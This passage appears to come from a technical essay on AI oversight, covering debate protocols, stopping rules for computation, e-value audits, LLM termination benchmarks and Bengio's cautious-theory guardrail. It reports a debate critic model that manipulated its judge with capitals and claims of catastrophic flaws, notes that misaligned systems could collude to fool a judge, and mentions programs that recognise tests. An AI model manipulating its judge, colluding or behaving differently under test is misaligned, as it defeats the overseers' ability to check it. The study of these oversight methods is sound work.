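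The guarantee requires a large estimator circuit, whose size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. The margin η has to be well below 1/256, or it would hide the difference between honest and dishonest provers. If η is a tenth of 1/256 and d = 3, the expression is about 7.5 billion times n for two subclaims per round (q = 2), and about 6 × 10^17 times n for ten. Each further round cuts the honest prover's guaranteed payoff to a quarter of its previous value, so η has to shrink too, which makes the estimator more than 16 times larger.

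Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists, but their proof doesn't provide a way to find it, because each of the small corrections described earlier uses the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. Training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The estimator also uses the prover's own strategy throughout, so giving the overseer a weaker model instead isn't enough. Since the proof constructs the estimator only after the prover's strategy is fixed, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

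Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen fixed an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version. Under the original theorem, an honest prover would have received a payoff of about 1/n. Its stability condition required that errors of up to ε in the subclaims' probabilities, each conditional on the answers before it, cause an error of at most ε/2 in the main claim. The repaired proof instead uses ρ-stability, which lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level and allows for correlated errors.

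If an estimator's errors are correlated, it could, with probability ε, get just enough subclaims wrong together to reverse the verdict. Each subclaim's overall probability would then be off by at most ε, but the main claim's would be off by ε. So under the new definition, errors aren't guaranteed to shrink from one level to the next, and ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims.

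### True arguments that fail

Many correct arguments have a much larger ρ than 4. The corrected paper shows that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when a known quantity, its fractional block sensitivity, is at most ρ. To calculate this quantity, we give a weight to every set of subclaims that would reverse the verdict if all their answers changed. The sets containing any one subclaim can have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight of all the sets that this limit allows.

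Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the verdict, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 papers support the claim, one mistake would reverse it, and ρ is 50. If a claim requires all of its q subclaims to be true, ρ is q.

That last case is a serious problem for the filing program's overseer, because "no run ever breaks the rule" is a claim of this kind. Suppose the program has 1,000 paths, all of them clean, and an honest prover splits them into ten groups of 100, then each of those into ten groups of 10, and then those into single paths. A dishonest estimator could claim that exactly one of the 1,000 paths breaks the rule and that each is equally likely to be the one. Its estimates would be completely wrong about the main claim but consistent in every round, and the error would show only at the end, when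 its probability for a single path is off by 0.001. The honest prover therefore gets 0.001, about a quarter of the 1/256 it would be guaranteed if the argument were stable. An overseer who looks for payoffs near 1/256 would reject the argument even though every step is true.

An overseer that rejects a sound safety argument may keep holding runs, at a loss of 1 each, which is much better than accepting a false argument. But if it rejected nearly every argument, debates would be pointless.

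Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments more stable by supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If a hundred tests of the filing program rely on the same faulty helper routine, they could all be wrong together, and the majority vote would then support a false claim. Stability alone affects only whether true arguments succeed, but an overseer who relies on voting also needs independence to avoid accepting false claims.

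*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. The opponent calculates the argument's sensitivity, and the prover loses immediately if it is above ρ. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. In the example with 66 supporting papers, the opponent would pick each paper with equal probability. If the main claim is false, at least 17 of the papers must be false, so the opponent has at least a 26% chance of picking a false one without knowing which ones are false.

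A debate with d rounds catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1/64 for ρ = 4 and d = 3. If the overseer repeats the debate 293 times, it has a 99% chance of catching the false claim, and a person has to judge at most 293 subclaims. With 99 subclaims per round, checking the whole argument would require 970,299 judgements. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average. An honest prover always wins if its argument is stable enough.

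But Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if its only way to learn about the subclaims at the bottom is to ask for judgements. To be right 99% of the time about an argument with sensitivity ρ at every level, such a protocol needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d judgements. For the 1,000 clean paths, where ρ is 10, that means at least 980 judgements, so the overseer might as well check every path.

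This limit doesn't apply if the overseer can also read how the judgements are made. The overseer can do this for the directory rule, because a program can judge each step, but not for a rule like "never mislead the user", because people make those judgements and their reasoning can't be read like code.

### Experiments so far

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate with language models they trained for both roles. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and stronger models judged the final claims. Most experiments used models with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

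The training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate between models with 3 billion parameters, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 0.5. A model with 8 billion parameters did no better after four days of training.

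Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn in training, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. That is hard to conclude from models this small, which couldn't split a claim coherently. They also write that their results don't refute the protocol. None of their debates tested arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

Ordinary debate has done better. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton also trained their mathematics models with an opponent that criticised each solution before the judge ruled on it, accuracy rose to a higher peak and levelled off instead of falling. Adding the opponent closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers.

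But the opponent learned to manipulate the judge too. Besides pointing out real mistakes, it wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to limit the length of its criticisms because accuracy collapsed in early experiments without a limit. They acknowledge that the limit may keep the opponent from explaining a subtle mistake. They also warn that debate works only if both systems are trying to win, and that two already misaligned systems could easily collude to fool the judge.

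## Deciding how much to compute before answering

Debates, path searches and test runs all take computing time, so the overseer has to decide when to stop. If it stops too early, it may hold safe runs or let through a violation that another hour would have revealed, but running too long wastes computation and keeps users waiting. AI researchers have studied this trade-off since the 1980s in programs that make plans, diagnose patients or play games.

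### Algorithms that can stop early

Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988, and Eric Horvitz developed essentially the same idea under the name "flexible computation". Path exploration is an example, because the overseer can stop it at any time and still have a lower and an upper limit on the filing program's violation rate. More exploration can only bring the two limits closer.

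To plan its time, the overseer needs a performance profile, which describes how good the answer is likely to be after a given amount of computing. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, use a table of probabilities Pr(q | t), estimated from the algorithm's past performance, where q is the quality of the answer after time t. A dynamic profile, Pr(q′ | q, Δt), gives the probability of reaching quality q′ after a further time Δt, given the current quality q.

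This works only if the overseer can tell how good the current answer is. An estimate's error is usually unknown until the exact answer is known, so Hansen and Zilberstein suggest measuring quality by a proven bound on the error. For path exploration, that bound could be the share of requests still unexplored. A profile can still mislead, as in the aircraft flap example, where the unexplored share fell quickly to 1.1% and then stayed there however long the tool ran.

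A contract algorithm needs to know its time limit in advance. For instance, a checker might divide its time among 20 specialised tools and have nothing useful to report if someone stops it halfway. An interruptible algorithm can give a useful answer whenever it is stopped.

Running a contract algorithm repeatedly with doubling time limits makes it interruptible. Suppose the overseer runs the checker for 1 minute, then for 2, 4 and 8 minutes, starting afresh each time. These runs finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes. If a user demands an answer just before minute 15, the best finished run is the 4-minute one, so the overseer has a little over a quarter of what it could have had by knowing the deadline. In general, a run of length 2^k finishes at time 2^(k+1) − 1. Just before that, the longest finished run has length 2^(k−1), so the overseer loses a factor of less than 4. (It has nothing at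 all before the first run finishes.)

*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) gives the worst-case factor as a²/(a − 1) when each run is a times as long as the one before, which is 4 for doubling and 4.5 for tripling. No schedule can guarantee a factor below 4. Under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve a factor of 4, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025).

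An overseer that can predict the deadline can scale the schedule so that one run finishes exactly at the predicted deadline. That run will have used half the total time, so the factor falls to 2. But if the deadline comes a moment earlier than predicted, that run is unfinished and the factor is 4 again. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore recommend planning to finish somewhat before the predicted deadline.

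### The value of another hour

The value of computation is the expected gain in decision quality from further computing, less its cost. I. J. Good proposed using this idea to control chess programs in 1968. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied it to medical decisions. In a slightly simplified notation, the expected value of computing for a further time t is

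EVC(t) = Σ p(v | t) × u(v) − u(v₀) − c(t).

Here v₀ is the current result, and the sum runs over the results v that the computation might give. The function u is the expected utility of the best decision given a result, and c(t) is the utility lost to computing and delay.

Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may need a mechanical ventilator, which is risky if she doesn't need it. The doctors should use it if the probability of respiratory failure is above a certain threshold, but calculating that probability takes time, during which her heart might stop.

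The filing program's overseer has a similar problem, with a threshold of 0.001. Suppose its credence in a violation on some request is 0.002, and further computing will change this to 0.02 with probability 10% or to 0 with probability 90%. If the overseer decides now, it holds the run and loses 1. If it computes first, it holds the run only 10% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.1. The computation is worth doing if the loss from doing it is less than 0.9. But if it could only change the credence to 0.0015 or 0.0025, the overseer would hold the run in either case, so the computation would be worthless.

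The same reasoning applies to decisions about the whole program. After the path analysis described earlier, the overseer knows that the violation rate is between 0.0002 and 0.0020. Suppose that looking up each request's path takes too long to do before every run, so the overseer has to make one decision for the next 1,000 runs. It will let them proceed only if even the upper limit is below 0.001. Each hour of exploration halves the unexplored share, and suppose it finds no new violations:

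| Hours of exploration | Lower limit | Unexplored share | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.00045 | 0.00065 |

Two hours are enough to decide. After that, letting the runs proceed loses at most 0.65 per run on average, compared with 1 for holding them, so letting all 1,000 proceed reduces the total loss by at least 350. A third hour would be wasted, because no result from it could raise the rate above 0.00065.

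Suppose instead that the first hour reveals a rule-breaking path taken by 0.0004 of all requests. The lower limit rises to 0.0006, and the upper limit falls only to 0.0015, because only clean paths bring it down. If no further violations appeared, the upper limit would be 0.00105 after a second hour, still slightly above 0.001, and 0.000825 after a third, so the overseer would need three hours instead of two. If more than 0.0008 of requests took the bad paths found in the first hour, the lower limit would pass 0.001, and the overseer could stop immediately and hold every run. The discovery might also give the overseer reason to expect more violations on the remaining paths, and so to doubt that another two hours would be clean.

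### Looking only one step ahead

To calculate the value of computation exactly, the overseer has to consider every later decision about whether to continue. A common shortcut is to compare stopping now with stopping after one more step. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this shortcut in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions. However, they also showed that the shortcut's underlying assumption doesn't hold in general.

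The shortcut of looking only one hour ahead fails in the two-hour example. One hour of exploration can lower the upper limit only to 0.0011, so the overseer would still hold every run. That hour therefore appears wasted, and an overseer using the shortcut never starts exploring.

Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the one-step rule is optimal if applying it takes negligible time and if, once another step isn't worth its cost, no later step will be either. This is true, for example, when each step is expected to improve the answer by no more than the one before and the cost per step never falls. It's not true of a search that makes no useful progress at first and a lot later. For such cases, they treat stopping as a series of decisions and work backwards from the end. The value of having an answer of quality q at time t is

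V(q, t) = max{ U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) × V(q′, t + Δt) },

where U(q, t) is the utility of stopping and acting on the answer, less the cost of the time used so far, and the sum covers the possible qualities q′ one step later.

Suppose an hour of exploration costs 10 and has a 70% chance of revealing no new violation. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that the overseer gives up and holds every run if it does find one. We can count the cost of each hour as it comes up:

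- After two clean hours, the overseer saves at least 350.
- After one clean hour, continuing is worth at least 0.7 × 350 − 10 = 235.
- At the start, continuing is worth at least 0.7 × 235 − 10 = 154.5.

So the overseer should start exploring. If an hour cost 150 instead, and the saving were exactly 350, starting would be worth −83.5, but continuing after one clean hour would be worth 95. In that case, the overseer should not start a new search but should finish one that is half done.

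Checking progress can reduce utility too, so Hansen and Zilberstein's method also chooses how long to compute before the next check. In the example where each hour reduces utility by 10, a check after the first hour has a 30% chance of saving the second, so it is worth 3. If a check reduces utility by more than 3, the overseer should explore for two hours without checking.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) studies the same problem for simulations and other random samples. It proves that whenever the one-step rule continues computing, the best possible policy does too, so the rule may stop too early but never too late. It also proves that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The actual number can be much larger. In one of the paper's examples, the evidence can keep cancelling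 out, so there is no limit on how long the best policy might continue.

Test runs of the filing program show how large the difference can be. Suppose the overseer must decide whether to allow one run, on a request it hasn't yet seen, and each test run costs 0.001. As in an earlier example, it starts with a 50% credence that the program never breaks the rule and spreads the other 50% evenly over all possible violation rates. Its credence in a violation is then 1/4, so without testing it would hold the run. One clean test would lower this to 1/9, still far too high to allow the run, so under the one-step rule the overseer holds the run without testing.

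But after 30 clean tests the credence would be 1/1,024, just below the threshold. The best policy is to keep testing until a test finds a violation or 122 tests have been clean. The expected loss, including the loss from running the tests, is about 0.59, compared with 1 for holding the run immediately. Perfect information would be worth about 0.5, so Hay and colleagues' theorem limits the expected number of tests to about 500. The actual expected number is about 64, because about half the time a violation ends the testing early.

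### Deciding how to decide

Calculating the value of another hour also takes computing time. The overseer could first calculate whether that calculation is worthwhile, but this would take time too. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes this as an infinite regress of problems that each take more computation than the last. Russell and Subramanian add in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original decision.

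One way to end the regress is to make the top level so simple that its cost is small and known. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide the total time into time for solving the problem, time for planning how to solve it, and a constant for working out the best division between the two. In their simplest model there is no planning, and the value of the answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt). If each second costs c, the best time to stop is

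t* = ln(k/c)/k,

which takes almost no time to calculate. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, it is 9.16 seconds. If the cost of delay doubles to 0.08, it falls to 2.23 seconds. At a cost of 0.1 or more, computing isn't worthwhile at all. The formula is only as good as the assumption that the answer improves along this curve, and someone has to find k from past experience.

The overseer's designers can also work out in advance when it should stop computing. Hansen and Zilberstein's method produces a table that lists whether to stop or continue for each time and quality, so during a run the overseer only has to look up the entry. Russell and Subramanian go further and judge an agent's whole program instead of its individual decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its hardware can run would do better in its environment. Designers could apply this idea to an overseer by testing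 simple rules, such as "explore for two hours, then hold every run unless the upper limit is below 0.001", on many monitored programs. They would choose the rule with the lowest average loss, including a penalty for computation.

The designers still have to decide how long to spend comparing rules, so this doesn't solve the philosophical problem. But they compare the rules only once, while the overseer may use the chosen rule thousands of times. This seems a good solution for a steady stream of similar programs, though it is less helpful for an unusual program that arrives only once.

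A logical inductor is easy to interrupt because it has a credence for every claim on every day. But it has no usable performance profile, because no computable function bounds how long it takes to become confident in a theorem. It also has credences about what further computing will show, including its own later credences, but these can be arbitrarily bad before any given date. With a practical approximation of a logical inductor, the overseer could measure how quickly credences in past claims became accurate, but only for claims it had managed to settle.

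### Stopping when the numbers look good

The bounds from path exploration are certain, so the overseer can check them as often as it likes and stop whenever they are good enough. But bounds from test runs, such as the rule of three, hold only if the overseer chose the number of runs in advance.

Suppose the true violation rate is 0.001, and the overseer keeps testing until the ordinary 95% upper bound falls below that. This takes about 3,000 runs if none breaks the rule, 4,740 if one does, 6,300 if two do and 7,750 if three do. A single check at any one of these points has a 5% chance of giving a false all-clear. An overseer that checks at all four has about an 11% chance of getting one, because each check adds another chance of error. If it keeps testing indefinitely, it is certain to get one eventually.

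(An overseer that relies on a prior doesn't have this problem. Its credence after 122 clean tests is the same whatever its reason for stopping, but the credence is only as good as the prior.)

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of runs, that solves the problem of repeated checks. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs such sequences under a wide range of conditions. An ordinary 95% interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate, whereas the intervals in a 95% confidence sequence have at least a 95% chance of *all* containing it, however long the testing continues. The overseer can therefore stop at any time, for any reason based on the results so far.

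One way to build these sequences is to bet against hypotheses. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings from betting against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. An e-process updates this number after every observation and gives an e-value whenever one stops.

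Suppose the overseer wants evidence against the hypothesis that the violation rate is at least p₀ = 0.001. It imagines a bettor who starts with 1 and bets that the rate is really some lower number q. After n runs with k violations, the bettor has

E_n = (q/p₀)^k × ((1 − q)/(1 − p₀))^(n − k).

Each clean run increases this amount slightly, and each violation reduces it a lot. If the true violation rate is p₀ or higher, the bettor doesn't gain on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the amount ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An overseer that lets runs proceed only once the amount reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of wrongly approving such a program, however often it checks.

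With q = 0, the bettor's wealth reaches 20 after 2,995 clean runs, the same number the rule of three requires, but a single violation permanently reduces it to 0. With q = 0.0002, reaching 20 takes 3,743 clean runs, but the bettor can recover from a violation with about 2,000 more runs. The overseer has to choose q before the tests, or at least choose each bet before seeing the run it applies to.

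To get a confidence sequence, one can imagine a separate bettor against every possible rate. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) describes the 95% interval as the rates whose bettors still have less than 20 times their starting money. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops good strategies for these bettors.

The same approach can handle a developer who keeps submitting new versions. For up to 20 versions, the overseer can raise the threshold for each one from 20 to 400. The chance of a false all-clear is then at most 1 in 400 for each version and 5% across all 20. With q = 0, this takes 5,989 clean runs per version instead of 2,995. These guarantees apply only to requests from the distribution the overseer tests, and they don't protect against a program that recognises tests.

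### Monitoring agents and limiting models' reasoning

Researchers have recently begun to apply e-values to AI agents, which carry out tasks in steps. *E-valuator* (2025) adds a sequential test to a verifier, a model that scores an agent's work after each step. Because the test is valid at every step, a monitor can act on the scores before the agent finishes.

If such a test starts from the hypothesis that the agent is behaving well, the 5% limit applies to false alarms, and the test may miss far more than 5% of violations. For the filing program's overseer, a missed violation is far worse than a hold, so the overseer should start from the hypothesis that the program is unsafe.

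According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), people who test AI systems are commonly advised to assemble 10 to 50 varied cases. Even if 50 randomly drawn cases were all clean, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be about 6%, or 60 times the filing program's threshold. Auditors also often choose each test based on earlier results, and the paper notes that no method based on e-values yet existed for such highly targeted audits.

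Other recent work concerns how long language models should reason before they answer. *Re-FORC* (2025) comes closest to estimating the value of computation. It forecasts how much more reasoning would improve the answer and stops the model when the expected improvement no longer justifies the extra computation. On four sets of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model using Re-FORC was as accurate as with an earlier method and used 26% less computation.

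*Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) trains a model to choose among almost no reasoning, brief reasoning and long reasoning before it starts. This is like fixing a contract algorithm's time limit in advance. The answers with less reasoning were more accurate than those with long reasoning, because the model had learned to save long reasoning for hard problems.

*Settle* (2026) instead trains a model to stop once its answer no longer changes. The training labels depend only on the model's own answers, so the model learns to recognise when its answer is stable, even if that answer is wrong. If an overseer used such a model to review the filing program, the model could miss the slow counter and quickly settle on "safe".

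More reasoning doesn't always help. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach the correct answer, continue reasoning and then abandon it. Such models aren't good anytime algorithms, because their answers can get worse with time. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports the same problem and measures the trade-off between accuracy and computation. With one penalty for computation, the best choice was to stop after about 6,000 tokens, which halved the computation and reduced accuracy by about 6%. When the penalty was doubled, the best choice was to stop after about 2,000 tokens.

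Whether an overseer should accept such a trade depends on which errors it adds. Suppose a model reviews every run of the filing program, 0.2% of runs would break the rule, and stopping early makes the model miss an additional 6% of those. The average loss then rises by 0.002 × 0.06 × 1,000 = 0.12 per run, about an eighth of the loss from a hold. Stopping early is worthwhile only if the computation it saves on each run is worth more than that.

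## Turning a credence into a decision to allow or stop

Once the overseer stops computing, it has some credence p that the run will break the rule, and it must let the run proceed or hold it. A hold loses 1. Letting the run proceed loses 1,000 with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is 1,000p on average. A hold is therefore better when

1,000p > 1, or p > 1/1,000.

In general, the overseer should hold a run when its credence that the run contains a violation is above the loss from a hold divided by the loss from a violation. If a hold causes a loss of 1 unit and a violation causes a loss of 1,000,000 units, the overseer should hold every run with a credence above 1 in a million.

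This assumes that a review catches every violation. If reviewers miss half of them, the average loss from a hold is 1 + 500p, and the threshold rises to 1/500. An overseer whose reviewers miss violations should hold fewer runs, because each hold prevents less harm.

Small errors in the credence don't matter much near the threshold. Suppose 0.12% of a certain kind of run break the rule, but the overseer's credence is 0.09%. The overseer lets these runs proceed and loses 1.2 per run on average, instead of the 1 it would lose by holding them. If half of the runs broke the rule, the overseer would lose 500 per run with the same credence. Too high a credence is never that bad, since an unnecessary hold loses only 1.

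### When the overseer has only an interval

Path analysis put the filing program's violation rate between 0.0002 and 0.0020, so an overseer that must treat all runs alike would lose between 0.2 and 2 per run on average by allowing them.

To minimise expected loss, the overseer needs credences about where in the interval the rate lies, because the decision depends on the average rate under those credences and not on the interval's width. If it spreads its credence evenly, the average is 0.0011, and it should hold the runs. If it gives 90% to the lower end and 10% to the upper end, the average is 0.00038, and it should let them proceed.

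An overseer that doesn't trust itself to choose these credences can compare worst cases instead. Letting the runs proceed could lose 2, while holding them loses 1, so it holds them. But this rule can be very cautious. With an interval from 0.0001 to 0.0012, the overseer would still hold every run, because letting them proceed could lose 1.2. It could instead minimise the worst regret, where regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice. For the same interval, the regret from letting the runs proceed is at most 0.2, while the regret from holding them could be 0.9, so the overseer should let them proceed.

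Holding a run is a form of abstention, because it leaves the decision to a reviewer. Suppose the overseer can also block a run outright, which loses 20 if the run would have been clean and nothing otherwise. Blocking then loses 20(1 − p) on average, which is less than the loss of 1 from a hold only if p is above 0.95. The overseer should therefore allow runs with p below 0.001, block those with p above 0.95, and send the rest to a reviewer. If it has an interval for p instead of a single value, a simple rule is to send the run to a reviewer whenever the interval includes either threshold.

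### A million runs

Suppose each of a million runs has a 0.0009 chance of breaking the rule. If the overseer allows them all, about 900 violations get through, for a loss of 900,000. Holding every run would lose 1,000,000, so the threshold gives the right answer as long as the total loss is the sum of the individual losses.

They may not add up if even one violation would be a disaster. At a rate of 1 in a million per run, the chance of at least one violation in a million runs is

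1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Keeping each run's probability of a violation below 1 in 100 million is enough to keep the chance of at least one violation below 1%. This works even if the runs aren't independent, because that chance is never more than the sum of the individual chances. But by the rule of three, the overseer would need 300 million clean test runs to support such a low rate.

Path counting makes this easier. About 998,000 of the million requests follow known clean paths, and the overseer can hold the 200 or so that follow known bad ones. It can then divide the 1% among the remaining 1,800, allowing each a chance of about 1 in 180,000. To support that rate, the overseer needs about 540,000 clean test runs on unexplored requests.

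The decision also depends on whether the violations share a cause. Suppose one unsettled fact about the code determines whether all million runs break the rule or none do, and the overseer has a credence of 0.0009 that they all do. The expected number of violations is again 900, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. The overseer can find out which by reviewing the first run, for a loss of 1. When violations are independent, reviewing one run reveals almost nothing about the others.

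### Asking language models whether programs terminate

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on whether each of 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software verification competition terminates on every input. About 66% of the programs do. The models could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states with a cycle that the program can repeat forever. A verification tool then checked the witness.

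The competition's scoring penalises mistakes heavily:

- A correct "terminates" earns 2 points.
- A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point with a valid witness and 0 without one.
- "Unknown" earns 0.
- A wrong "does not terminate" loses 16 points.
- A wrong "terminates" loses 32 points.

These numbers imply thresholds, as the losses do for the filing program. Let p now be the credence that a program terminates. Answering "terminates" earns 2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32 points on average, which is positive only if p is above 32/34, or about 94.1%. If the model is certain that its witness is valid, answering "does not terminate" earns (1 − p) − 16p = 1 − 17p, which is positive only if p is below 1/17, or about 5.9%. Between these thresholds, the model should answer "unknown". A model whose only information is that 66% of the programs terminate should therefore answer "unknown" every time.

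If the witness is valid only with probability w, the second threshold becomes w/(16 + w). The best model gave valid witnesses for about 41% of its correct "does not terminate" answers, which would lower the threshold to 2.5%.

The models couldn't calculate these thresholds because the prompt didn't include the point values. They were told only that wrong answers lose points and that a wrong "terminates" loses the most.

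Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers from each model for each program. They scored single answers and also votes among ten answers drawn at random from the 20. They counted a vote as "unknown" unless all the answers other than "unknown" agreed. They also calculated F1, which combines the share of a model's answers of one type that are right with the share of programs of that type that it identifies. A perfect F1 is 1, and "unknown" counts as a mistake.

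| Model | Score, one answer | Score, vote of ten | F1 for terminating / non-terminating, one answer | F1 for terminating / non-terminating, vote of ten | Valid witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.63 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.59 | 24.8% |
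| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 0.73 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.50 | 27.3% |

The maximum score was 4,079. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than every specialised tool except the competition's winner, PROTON, which scored 3,685. The score gives four categories of programs equal weight, so one mistake in the smallest category, which has 34 programs, counts as much as more than 50 mistakes in the largest.

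CWM did better than Qwen3-32B, which is about the same size. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team trained CWM partly on line-by-line records of running Python programs, including more than 120 million functions (*CWM*, 2025). This training may have helped, but the two models also differ in other ways.

Voting lowered Qwen3-32B's F1 but raised its score by 2,670 points. The score should matter more to an overseer because it reflects how bad each mistake is. GPT-4o's single answers scored far below the 0 it would have got by always answering "unknown".

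Agreement among ten answers isn't a credence, because a model that answers "terminates" 90% of the time will give that answer ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and a model can also be consistently wrong. Sultan and colleagues treat the rate of "unknown" answers as a measure of calibration, but they didn't ask the models for probabilities, so they couldn't compare stated probabilities with actual frequencies.

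Even if they had, 2,328 programs would be too few to check calibration at the filing program's threshold. Suppose a model gave 1,500 programs a 99.9% probability of terminating. If it were well calibrated, one or two of them would run forever, and if the true figure were 99.7%, four or five would. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. All five models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

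The witnesses are useful because once a tool has validated one, the overseer has a proof that the program can run forever and doesn't need to trust the model. The competition required no such proof for "terminates", even though a wrong answer of "terminates" is worse. A ranking function could provide one. Its value falls with every pass through a loop but can't fall forever. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) is about getting language models to produce these functions. The filing program's overseer should likewise ask a model for a proof that a path is clean whenever a tool can check the proof.

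### A guardrail that uses the most cautious plausible theory

An overseer of an AI agent may not know what effects the agent's actions will have. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail for this case. The guardrail assigns a probability to each of many theories of the world and updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem as data arrive. Before each action, it calculates an upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

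The guardrail takes its bound from the most cautious theory it still counts as plausible. Suppose the overseer assigns 95% probability to a theory under which a filing request is safe, and 5% to one under which the request has a 1% chance of causing a violation. The average chance of a violation is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the overseer should let the run proceed. But if the guardrail counts a theory with 5% probability as plausible, it uses that theory's 1% and blocks the run.

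The guardrail ranks theories by probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm at every step is no more than the largest chance given by any plausible theory. This holds even if the data aren't independent.

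The proof resembles the one for betting against a hypothesis. If P_t is the probability of the true theory after t observations, 1/P_t doesn't rise on average. So the chance that P_t ever falls below δ times its initial value is at most δ. As long as P_t stays above that level, it is also above α, and the guardrail keeps the true theory.

The guarantee requires a very small α if there are many theories. If the true theory starts with a probability of 1 in a million and δ is 5%, α has to be below 5 in 100 million. The guardrail must then consider extremely unlikely theories, and some of them will probably predict harm from almost any action.

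Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and a reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the game. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes slightly better or worse.

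Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10%. If every action in a 25-step game carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion would be 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%.

### What the guardrail assumes about computation

The game had only 1,024 possible theories, so a computer could go through them all. Bengio and colleagues list these open problems for realistic cases: calculating the probabilities, finding the cautious theory and correcting for approximation errors.

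The guardrail handles uncertainty about which theory is true, but it assumes that what each theory implies is known. For the filing program, the overseer has the code and today's request, so it has the true theory of what the program will do. Under that theory, the probability of a violation is 0 or 1, but the guardrail would have to finish the run to find out which.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions but has no goals. A neural network would estimate the probabilities, and the paper calls the part of its error that more computation would reduce "computational uncertainty". It recommends putting a confidence interval around each estimate and using a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. But it acknowledges that training can miss good theories, and that no feasible amount of computation can guarantee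 finding them all. A confidence interval wouldn't reveal the slow counter in the filing program if training had missed that possibility.

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes a guardrail that rejects an action if it is likely to cause harm. This standard is too lenient for the filing program, because the overseer should hold a run that has even a 1% chance of a violation.

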